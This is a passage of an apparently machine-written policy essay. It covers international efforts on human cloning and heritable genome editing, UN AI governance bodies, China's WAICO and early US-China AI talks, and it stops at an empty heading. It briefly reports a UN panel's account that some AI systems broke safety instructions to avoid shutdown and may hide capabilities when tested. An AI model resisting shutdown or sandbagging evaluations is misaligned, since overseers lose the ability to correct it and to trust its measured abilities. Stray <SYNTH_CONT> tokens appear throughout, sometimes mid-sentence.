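Supporters of a total ban also had a practical argument, similar to the one the American consultants made about uranium mines in 1946. If laboratories may legally make cloned embryos, only a short medical procedure separates research from a pregnancy, and no inspector is likely to see it. A total ban would make the first cloned embryo illegal, whatever the scientist intended. This is a good argument for anyone who thinks the research has little value, but a country that wants the research can treat the same risk as a reason to license laboratories and count their embryos, as Britain did.

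The assembly's legal committee was due to choose between the two drafts on 6 November 2003. Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the matter for two years, saying that it took no side. The committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions and 17 states absent. The United Nations roll call shows an unusual majority, in which Iran and Saudi Arabia voted with China, India, Russia, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. Belgium, which had proposed one of the drafts, spoke in favour of the delay, arguing that a vote would be divisive. Uganda, a member of the Islamic organisation and a sponsor of the total ban, voted against the delay. Nigeria's delegate pointed out that the committee had already postponed the question for a year, and asked why it should now wait two years and whether the next delay would be four.

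The United States had lobbied hard for a vote, as CBS News' *U.N. Shelves Cloning Ban* reported. Its position was clearly weakened by the fact that the treaty would have been stricter than American law, as The Washington Times (2003) pointed out. The House of Representatives had passed a total ban, but the Senate had not, and a treaty would have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate. In December the full assembly shortened the delay to one year. Aschwanden's *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* reports that the United States and Costa Rica had meant to force a vote on their treaty and apparently found that they would lose.

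Neither they nor Belgium ever got a treaty. In November 2004 the committee avoided another close vote by switching to a non-binding declaration, for which Italy supplied the text. The voting then went as follows.

| Date | Motion | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Postpone the treaty for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Belgium: cite UNESCO's condemnation of reproductive cloning | 59 | 47 | 41 |
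| 18 February 2005 | Belgium: delete the paragraph on protecting human life | 48 | 57 | 42 |
| 18 February 2005 | Belgium: replace the paragraph on cloning | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| 18 February 2005 | Committee approves the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly adopts the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The declaration asks governments to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would condemn all cloning, or "to the extent that", which would let each state decide which forms are incompatible. Britain voted against the declaration because others could read it as condemning all cloning. South Africa considered the ambiguity deliberate and abstained. The declaration also asks states to prohibit genetic engineering techniques that "may be contrary to human dignity",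 without naming any.

The 84 states that voted for the declaration made up 44 per cent of the UN's membership. France and Germany had started the process together, but Germany voted in favour and France against. Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home, yet voted against because the text lacked consensus. In 2003 Spain had called the matter too urgent to postpone, but after a change of government it too voted against. Singapore's delegate said that those who wanted to ban medical research had "hijacked" a concern that everybody shared, according to the United Nations press release *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). The United Nations record shows that several states announced on the day of the final vote that the declaration would not affect their policy.

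The total-ban group preferred no treaty to a partial one, but the states that wanted a partial ban could have concluded their own treaty, as a group of governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines outside the usual UN forum. They did not try. Most of them already had a national ban or could pass one, so a treaty would have changed little for them. It would have been useful mainly in countries with no law on the subject, where a clinic might open. No government wanted cloned children, which made agreement look easy but also meant that nobody lost much by failing to agree.

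### UNESCO's second attempt

*Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable*, published by the United Nations University in 2007, found strong evidence that a ban on reproductive cloning was becoming part of customary international law, the rules that bind states because states follow them and regard them as law. More than 50 states had outlawed reproductive cloning. But the report also warned that without an express prohibition, the International Court of Justice might rule that cloning in some countries was legal.

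UNESCO's director-general asked its bioethics committee of independent experts to look into a treaty. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, reports that a working group recommended a convention in 2008, called it premature in 2009 and recommended some binding instrument again in 2010, while a parallel committee of government representatives kept resisting. In October 2010 the American delegation wondered why the idea was "back on the table". When Germany and Brazil also preferred to keep things as they were, one of the experts asked why a treaty had been timely in 2001 but was premature nine years later.

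By then the experts had begun to disagree as well. In 2011 some wanted to vote on the working group's statement, but the chair refused because the committee had always worked by consensus. He thought the committee would never reach consensus on a ban, since the real dispute was about the status of the early embryo. UNESCO dropped the matter. In 2015 both committees were more favourable to a ban but made no practical progress.

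The chair's diagnosis explains the length of the dispute better than the science does. In 2006 and 2007 Shinya Yamanaka and others learned to turn ordinary body cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. Research cloning lost much of its medical promise, and with it most of the practical reason for refusing a total ban. This should have made a deal easier if states had only been bargaining over research. But one side still regarded the embryo as a human life, and the other still did not want to write that view into international law.

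Langlois hopes that a broader group that shares knowledge and tests what is feasible might do better than government delegates bargaining over interests. It might, but UNESCO's own experts also reached a deadlock, even though they had no interests to bargain over.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV and the mother did not. Clinics can prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, so the edit could only have protected the girls later in life. It did not reproduce the natural mutation that makes some people resistant to HIV, and it may have missed some of the girls' cells. A third child whose genome he had edited was born in 2019.

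A reporter for MIT Technology Review, not an inspector, discovered the experiment by finding documents in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. He Jiankui then published videos about the births. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not raised a public alarm. An edited child looks like any other, so he might well have kept the births secret if he had wanted to.

China could punish He Jiankui only indirectly because, as *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* points out, it then forbade heritable editing through guidelines, which are harder to enforce than a statute. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. In March 2021 implanting an edited or cloned human embryo became a crime under a new article of the criminal code, with a maximum sentence of seven years.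 He left prison in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research.

The scientists' reaction was less severe than the public's. An international summit on genome editing was about to open in Hong Kong when the news broke, and its organisers declared the risks too great to permit trials "at this time". But according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, they also said it was time to define a responsible pathway towards such trials, which suggested that they objected partly to He's timing.

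In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others replied in *Nature* by calling for a moratorium. Governments would promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow it only if it gave public notice, discussed its plan with other countries for perhaps two years, judged the use justified and found broad agreement among its own people. No country could veto another's decision, so the agreement would govern pace and procedure while each country decided for itself whether to allow heritable editing.

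The American national academies and Britain's Royal Society convened an international commission, which reported in September 2020. It concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without introducing unwanted ones. It recommended limiting initial uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of otherwise having an unaffected child. It also recommended two international bodies, one to assess the science and one to advise before anybody moved to a new class of uses. Under these recommendations, a country would have had to consider each step separately, and enhancement would have come much later than the initial uses.

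After the scandal, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up its own committee, whose governance framework was published in July 2021. The framework recommended an international registry of trials, a way to report illegal or unsafe research, and measures against clinics that move to countries with weak rules. These would have been useful against He Jiankui. However, the framework is only advice, and the WHO cannot close a clinic. In March 2023 a third summit, in London, declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" because neither safety standards nor governance systems were in place.

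### Counting the bans

The best-known survey of national rules, by Françoise Baylis and colleagues in 2020, covered 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96, according to *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Of these 96, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of the 75 (Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates) had exceptions. No country expressly permitted it. Twenty-three countries prohibited editing embryos in laboratory research, and 11 expressly allowed it. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* summarises an older survey of 39 countries, which similarly found 25 bans in legislation and four in guidelines.

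Baylis and colleagues counted guidelines, codes and treaties as well as statutes. Two of the four researchers worked at the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, although this does not make the count wrong. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* raises a more general difficulty in interpreting the numbers: lawmakers wrote many of the rules before gene editing existed, so courts would have to decide whether the old wording covers it. For instance, a law against cloning may not apply to an edited embryo that is not a clone.

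The United States has no federal criminal ban. Instead, since the end of 2015, Congress has attached a clause to the budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial with edited embryos, and no such trial can lawfully start without the agency's consent. The clause works like a prohibition, but Congress has to renew it every year, and it would lapse if a spending bill left it out.

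In 2025 American investors began to fund embryo editing as a business. Manhattan Genomics launched to correct inherited disease in embryos, and another company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be safe. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would not proceed unless the research showed the technique to be safe. If such a company found a willing host country, that would be the first real test of the bans.

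The rest of the industry was alarmed, and in May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members mostly treat patients whose children will not inherit the change, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that work. Governments would have to carry out a moratorium. The WHO is the most obvious body to coordinate them, but it became weaker when the United States, where both companies started, left in January 2026.

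### Treatment and enhancement

The Oviedo Convention contains the clearest legal line between treating people and improving them, but it permits "preventive" interventions, and prevention is hard to separate from improvement. A healthy person who edits a gene to lower her cholesterol is preventing heart disease, but if her cholesterol falls below the level almost anyone has naturally, she has also acquired a trait outside the normal range. Vaccines do something similar, though few people call them enhancement. He Jiankui's edit is ambiguous in the same way, because he presented it as protection against a disease, yet it was meant to give the twins a resistance that most people lack.

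Lawyers can address this by judging a procedure by its purpose rather than its effects, as Article 13 does. That test excludes an edit to give an athlete bigger muscles, but it allows one that prevents dementia and also sharpens memory, provided a doctor can honestly say that dementia was the reason. Most gains in ability could probably qualify as medical treatment in this way. A treaty might prevent this by listing the diseases that may be treated, but someone would then have to decide when to add to the list.

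Laws on editing do not apply to choosing among embryos, because nothing is edited. Article 14 of the Oviedo Convention forbids parents to use fertility treatment to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious sex-linked disease. The convention has no equivalent rule for height or intelligence, and some American companies now offer parents genetic predictions of such traits. The effects are small so far. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score for IQ would add about 2.5 points over the average embryo.

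UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states adopted in Samarkand in November 2025, is the main international text on non-genetic changes to the brain. It covers devices that record or alter brain activity, from implants that help paralysed patients to headbands sold to consumers. Much of it concerns the privacy of brain data and the danger that employers will monitor their staff. On enhancement, it advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing. It recommends safeguards and free consent for adults rather than a general ban.

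This position is softer than Article 13, and not only because a recommendation is not binding. A device can be removed, or at least switched off, and its user is normally the person who agreed to it, whereas an inherited edit affects people who never agreed. The difference shrinks if people need enhancement to keep their jobs, since consent then means little. UNESCO's members must report on what they do about the recommendation, but they face no penalty for doing nothing. The United States has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

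### Principle or convenience

An optimist could argue that if states can restrain themselves on heritable human genome editing without inspectors or sanctions, they may be able to do so with other technologies that change what people are. Dozens of countries with different religions and political systems prohibit the practice, no country openly allows it, and the one scientist known to have done it went to prison. Opinion surveys also tend to find more support for editing against disease than for enhancement.

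A pessimist would reply that states gave up nothing they wanted. Cloning and embryo editing were dangerous for the child, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease could already have healthy children by testing their embryos. Neither technique promised any military advantage. India's delegate came close to admitting that his country was giving up nothing it wanted in 2005, when he said it opposed reproductive cloning because of its doubtful "safety, success, utility and ethical acceptability". Better technology could remove the first three doubts. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of statements by scientific and ethical bodies, likewise found that most opposed heritable editing at the current time, which suggests that they were not objecting on principle.

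Choosing between these readings requires cases where a technique became useful to somebody. Research cloning was one such case, and the agreement broke down over it. Another is mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small set of faulty genes outside the cell's nucleus with those of a second woman. Daughters pass the change on to their own children. Britain legalised the technique in 2015, after its regulator considered it safe enough, and the government adopted a definition of genetic modification that excluded it. In 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported eight births using the technique. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* expected the law to lead to permission for editing the nuclear genome as well, but it had not done so ten years after it passed, so allowing one exception does not necessarily lead to abandoning the whole rule.

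Germany is the best evidence for optimism. Its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 forbids creating embryos for research, and German scientists have complained for years that this keeps them out of a promising field. Parliament has kept the ban despite some loss to German research. Members of the Oviedo Convention have accepted the same ban, but Germany's reasons owe much to its history of eugenics, and Britain still licenses such research. Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019), in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, identify such differences in values and health needs as a central problem for any international rule.

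International agreement on banning human cloning and genome editing seems to rest mostly on convenience, but some national bans may be more durable. A ban that a country adopts when it has little to gain from the technology can last after the potential gains grow, because repealing it takes a majority and a public debate. Early bans therefore have some value even if countries passed them out of convenience. It is much less certain that they would survive if a rival country's edited children were found to be doing noticeably better at school, and no government has yet faced that decision.

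## The United Nations AI panel and dialogue, and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments tried to write a treaty on cloning and ended with an ambiguous declaration. On AI, the United Nations General Assembly has begun more modestly, by creating a panel to assess the science and a dialogue where governments can talk. China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose members can decide matters by vote. The UN and WAICO both accept any state, so they are obvious candidates to host a decision about what should come after present-day humanity, although nobody has asked either to do so.

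### How the UN bodies came about

Both UN bodies originated in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. Russia tried at the last minute to add a clause to the Pact against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the clause. It then adopted the Pact without a vote, and the United States, then under President Biden, accepted it.

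The Assembly did not settle the details until August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, the resolution set the terms for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments meet every year and companies, researchers and campaigners can take part. It also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* notes that they are meant to be independent of any government, institution or company. The Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

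The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Paraguay and the United States voted against. The US delegate called the panel an overreach and said that the UN had no business dictating how to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The panel can only write reports, but it may still influence treaties. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, also only writes reports, and governments signed a climate treaty two years after its first one.

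China, Germany and the United States each have two members on the AI panel, and no other country has more than one. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, whom Faggella's grid places in the square for progress by treaty, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

Negotiators had disagreed about how much say governments should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the talks, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. The resulting panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts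 and approve its summaries, which is one reason a full round of its reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year and can publish short briefs in between, though with less scrutiny.

This independence makes the AI panel easier for governments to ignore. A government will find it awkward to disown a climate summary that its own delegates have approved line by line. Oweke also points out that the negotiators left the panel's rules of procedure open because they could not agree on detailed principles.

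### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported rapid progress in AI in its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, which tests scientific reasoning at doctoral level, it had risen from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent. The panel also cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

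The panel questions how well such tests work. Some systems were trained on the answers, and many tests are now too easy to show which of two very capable systems is better. Systems can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and might then hide what they can do. So governments have less reliable measurements of the most capable systems, which they most need to understand.

The panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which plan and act on their own towards a goal, will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further. The panel adds that systems that may eventually outsmart people are harder to control,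 which is the closest it comes to discussing successor AI. Bengio said in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

The figures on concentration matter most for anyone hoping that the world will decide together:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
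|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |

Private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable models in 2025, so companies make most of the decisions about safeguards and when a system is safe enough to release. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

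### The long term as a forecast

The panel hardly considers where AI should lead. It mentions superintelligence in passing, when explaining how the meaning of "AI" has shifted. Its short list of possible trajectories ends with an undated "long-term" stage in which AI agents organise and improve themselves, progress accelerates exponentially, AI becomes an economic actor, and the technology converges with others such as biotechnology. This could easily describe a transition beyond current human potential, but the panel presents it as a forecast, without mentioning that people might want to prevent this stage, bring it about, or aim for a different one.

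The mandate explains part of this. The panel is supposed to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and evidence alone cannot show whether a posthuman future would be good. But the panel does not follow this strictly. It makes some recommendations, though few people would object to them. It writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, that the global South needs investment, and that action is needed on AI agents.

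The panel could say much more about the long term without prescribing anything. In 2015 governments asked the IPCC to compare a world that warms by 1.5 degrees with one that warms by more, and it published the comparison in 2018 without choosing a target. The AI panel could describe a few long-term futures, such as one in which AI stays a tool, one in which people enhance themselves to keep up, and one in which AI takes over most decisions. For each, it could explain what would have to happen first and when the choice would become hard to reverse. This would be a first draft of the map that Faggella wants. The panel writes that it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so the Dialogue could request these descriptions.

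The comparison with climate is limited because AI has no equivalent of temperature, which climate scientists can use to sort futures, with shared physics to estimate roughly what each degree does. A panel of 40 people with different values might also be unable to agree on how to describe a future in which humans have become unimportant, since even using a word like "loss" means taking a side.

### Geneva and after

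The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, and over 60 ministers. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

These two ambassadors published a non-binding summary of the meeting in September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI holds promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks, and that unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines which countries benefit. Few governments would disagree with either. The ambassadors also noted that views still differ on the "scope,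 priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which cover nearly everything negotiators would need to settle.

Campaigners wanted firmer results. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, they asked for bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that helps to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, among other measures. These are all restraints, and the campaigners did not propose a direction either.

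The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. The panel's first full annual report should be ready by then. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because the Dialogue must, for the first time, produce something that governments have negotiated. Governments will have to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Digital Compact in September 2027. Anyone who wanted the UN to consider the long-term direction of AI would have to get it accepted as a priority area, ahead of subjects that many delegations find more pressing, such as electricity for data centres.

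### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva meeting closed, 29 countries signed the founding agreement there. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter, take "a people-centered approach" and make sure AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

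The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July. By 12 August, China's foreign minister was referring to 38 founding states. None of them belongs to the European Union or the G7, the group of large, rich democracies that includes the United States.

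*Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), a column by Anna Sytnik in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the most detailed account of the agreement. Any state may join. Each member has one vote in the council, which tries to reach consensus and, failing that, can decide by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI and plans to train specialists, run joint projects and help countries coordinate their technical standards. Its only permanent organs are the council and a secretariat, so it has no standing scientific body. Members settle disputes by consultation, without binding arbitration.

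WAICO's legal status is uncertain. In November 2026, Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* reported that China was the first country to ratify the agreement. Russia has also accepted it. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the effective date of both the Russian decree and the agreement itself, but the two may not take effect on the same date. The members have already held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian diplomat also condemned the military use of AI by the United States and Israel, although military AI is outside the organisation's civilian remit.

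Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compare it with 14 other international arrangements on AI. They score how much each founding text emphasises certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combine five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scores +2, the UN panel and Dialogue together score 0, and the European Union's AI Act scores −2. The study concludes that WAICO is the only established body that is open to any state, does not require shared values, and puts development first. Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI ask members to share democratic values, and the UN is open to all states but ties AI to human rights.

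The index adds three terms and subtracts only two, so a body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, and the UN's score of zero is not quite neutral. WAICO gets the highest possible score for breadth of membership, but this measures who may join. The 38 states that had signed by August are about a fifth of the UN's membership.

Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for organisation, tying it with two declarations for the lowest score in the set. They were writing in June 2026, before anyone had signed the WAICO agreement. The agreement now provides for most of what they found missing, including a secretariat, contributions from members and voting rules, so on paper WAICO would score about as well as the Western bodies.

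### The two as hosts

| | UN panel and Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All 193 UN members may join the Dialogue; 40 experts sit on the panel | 38 signatories by August 2026 |
| Subject | Non-military AI | Civilian AI |
| Decision rule | Broad consensus on the panel; governments are to seek common understandings | Consensus, then two thirds, with one vote per state |
| Expertise | A standing scientific panel | No standing scientific body |
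| Speed | A report and a meeting every year, with briefs in between | Untested |
| Independence | Experts serve in a personal capacity | Based in Shanghai, with no limit on one donor's share |
| Power to bind | None | A treaty, but without binding arbitration |

Neither host has inspectors or penalties. Both leave out military AI, where the pressure to race is likely to be strongest. The Assembly's resolution excludes it explicitly, and the panel interprets the exclusion as covering even some risks from chemical and biological weapons. The exclusion probably made both bodies easier to create, but an agreement limited to civilian AI will not reassure a government that fears losing a war to a rival's AI.

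WAICO's main advantage is its voting rule. If all 38 signatories become full members, 26 of them could pass a decision against the other 12, whereas one determined government can hold up a text that needs consensus. Faggella did not specify a voting rule for his world body. WAICO's rule would be less useful for a choice about humanity's future, because WAICO could not force the losing states to comply. China would be especially hard to outvote, because it hosts the secretariat and is likely to supply much of the technology that other members joined to get.

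The UN does better at allowing for revision. The Assembly can change the panel's mandate with another resolution, the Digital Compact comes up for review in 2027, and the panel expects to update its findings continually. These provisions help guard against lock-in, but the main safeguard is that neither UN body has decided anything that could be locked in.

The founding language of both bodies contains a direction, although neither was set up to choose one. WAICO's approach is "people-centered", and the Digital Compact commits governments to ensure human oversight of technology. Read literally, the Compact means that 193 governments have agreed that AI should remain under human control, which rules out Faggella's worthy successor, though they probably did not think of it in these terms. The Compact does not specify how long the oversight should last, or what should happen if AI systems become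 wiser than the people overseeing them. Neither body's remit would cover someone who wanted to change the overseers by editing their genes.

### Critics and defenders

Critics of the UN panel doubt that it can keep politics out of its work. Bradley McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already political. He says the panel treats the spread of AI as broadly desirable and asks how more countries can take part rather than whether they should. He has a point, since a panel whose terms of reference are "opportunities, risks and impacts" is unlikely to conclude that the world should do without AI. Defenders can reply that governments would be worse off without the panel, because most lack the staff to assess the most advanced systems and would depend on what companies and two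 rival powers tell them.

A second complaint is that the panel depends on companies. Oweke notes that four of its 40 members have their main job at large American technology firms, and doubts that the panel can be fully insulated from those firms. But firms build nearly all the leading systems, so a panel without any of their staff would know less about its subject. Four members also cannot control a report that needs broad agreement, although they might soften the occasional sentence.

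McNeil's objection to the UN's plans for developing countries is harder to answer. A proposed Global Fund on AI would help these countries get computing power and skills, but if the largest firms contribute the equipment and models, the countries will depend on those firms more than before. The panel itself warns that countries using foreign systems may gain access to AI but lose practical control over it. It discusses "open-weight" models as one remedy, since a country can run them on its own machines and the maker cannot switch them off. The panel concedes that these models are also easier to misuse because the maker cannot intervene.

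WAICO has the same problem, with China as the supplier. Sytnik asks whether it will give the global South real technological strength or merely extend Chinese influence. Companies may donate to WAICO, and she finds no limit on any donor's share and no compulsory public register of donations. Developing countries may still be better off with two suppliers competing for them than with one, provided they are allowed to deal with both. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and then became a founding member of WAICO. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries could lose their place in the American system if they also join the Chinese one.

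The most important objection for a joint decision is that universal membership achieves little without the states that lead in AI. The United States has three quarters of the computing power the panel counted, but it voted against appointing the panel and is not a founder of WAICO. Its government has chosen to discuss superintelligence directly with China. In 1946, ten votes out of twelve could not make the Soviet Union give up its bomb programme, and 117 votes are no more likely to stop an American company from training a model.

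Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN must lead on global AI governance. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity while other channels for cooperation are shrinking. The strongest argument for the UN route is legitimacy. A successor AI built in California or Hangzhou would also decide the future of people in Lagos, and the UN is the only one of these hosts where nearly every government already has a seat.

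The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how the two claims might fit together. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the draft. Countries without the bomb then pressed for changes, including the promise of disarmament talks, and in 1968 the General Assembly commended the result by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The two superpowers made the bargain, but the Assembly improved the terms for weaker states and gave the treaty a standing that a private deal would have lacked. A decision on AI could go the same way if the United States and China agreed on something first. However, the weaker states had some leverage in 1968 because the treaty was useless unless they signed it. They would have less over an AI agreement, because the United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest clusters and need fewer other countries to sign.

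### Future generations

The Assembly's 2024 package also contained a Declaration on Future Generations, the UN text that comes closest to a mandate on the far future. It describes future generations as those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. In it, governments promise to take those generations' interests into account, plan with more foresight and manage the risks of new technologies. It is not binding, and it contains no request for any body to decide, or even study, what kind of beings those generations should be.

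The Declaration also does not create an institution to speak for future generations. Governments took note of Guterres's proposal for a special envoy but did not establish the post in the text. In 2021 he had also suggested that the Trusteeship Council look after the interests of future generations, but the Declaration does not give it that role. The council is a principal organ of the UN that has been idle since the last territory under its care, Palau, became independent in 1994.

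UNESCO's members took a clearer position in November 1997, when they adopted the lesser-known Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations at the same conference that adopted the declaration on the human genome. Article 3 says that people now alive should ensure that humankind continues, and that nobody may undermine "the nature and form of human life". On a strict reading, this puts the world in the preservation column of Faggella's grid and forbids serious enhancement as well as replacement by AI. The delegates were more likely thinking of cloning, since Dolly the cloned sheep had been in the news all year. No court or agency enforces the article, and hardly anyone in the present debate cites it.

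The Assembly plans to review the 2024 Declaration at a high-level meeting during the session that opens in September 2028. Governments could use that meeting to ask the scientific panel to compare long-term futures, or to assign an envoy to keep the question open. The session begins a few weeks before the American presidential election, and the result may determine whether the United States, which has the most computing power, takes any part in the work.

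## The talks between the United States and China on superintelligence

The American government does not want a world body to govern AI, but it is willing to discuss AI with China. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. American officials call the talks a dialogue on superintelligence, though they use the word for advanced AI in general. Neither government has reported any discussion of whether people should build something far cleverer than themselves. So far, the talks have led to a promise of "guardrails", a statement that humans should control major military decisions, and plans for a hotline.

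### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to four participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, the American delegation wanted to discuss the danger that AI would escape human control. The Chinese delegation treated this as an academic worry and quickly turned to export controls, the American rules that stop companies from selling the most advanced chips to China. The two sides agreed on nothing and held no second round.

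Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally regard American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. They had some reason to, since Sullivan himself had said in a September 2022 speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced chips, and Washington announced its first broad chip controls three weeks later.

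The second meeting went better. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment was narrower than the agreement the Los Angeles Times describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It would still allow an AI system to analyse radar data for a president. If the system mistook a flock of birds for missiles and the president ordered a launch in response, that would not break the commitment. Both governments also gave up little by making it, because neither was planning to let a machine start a nuclear war.

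Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found little interest.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

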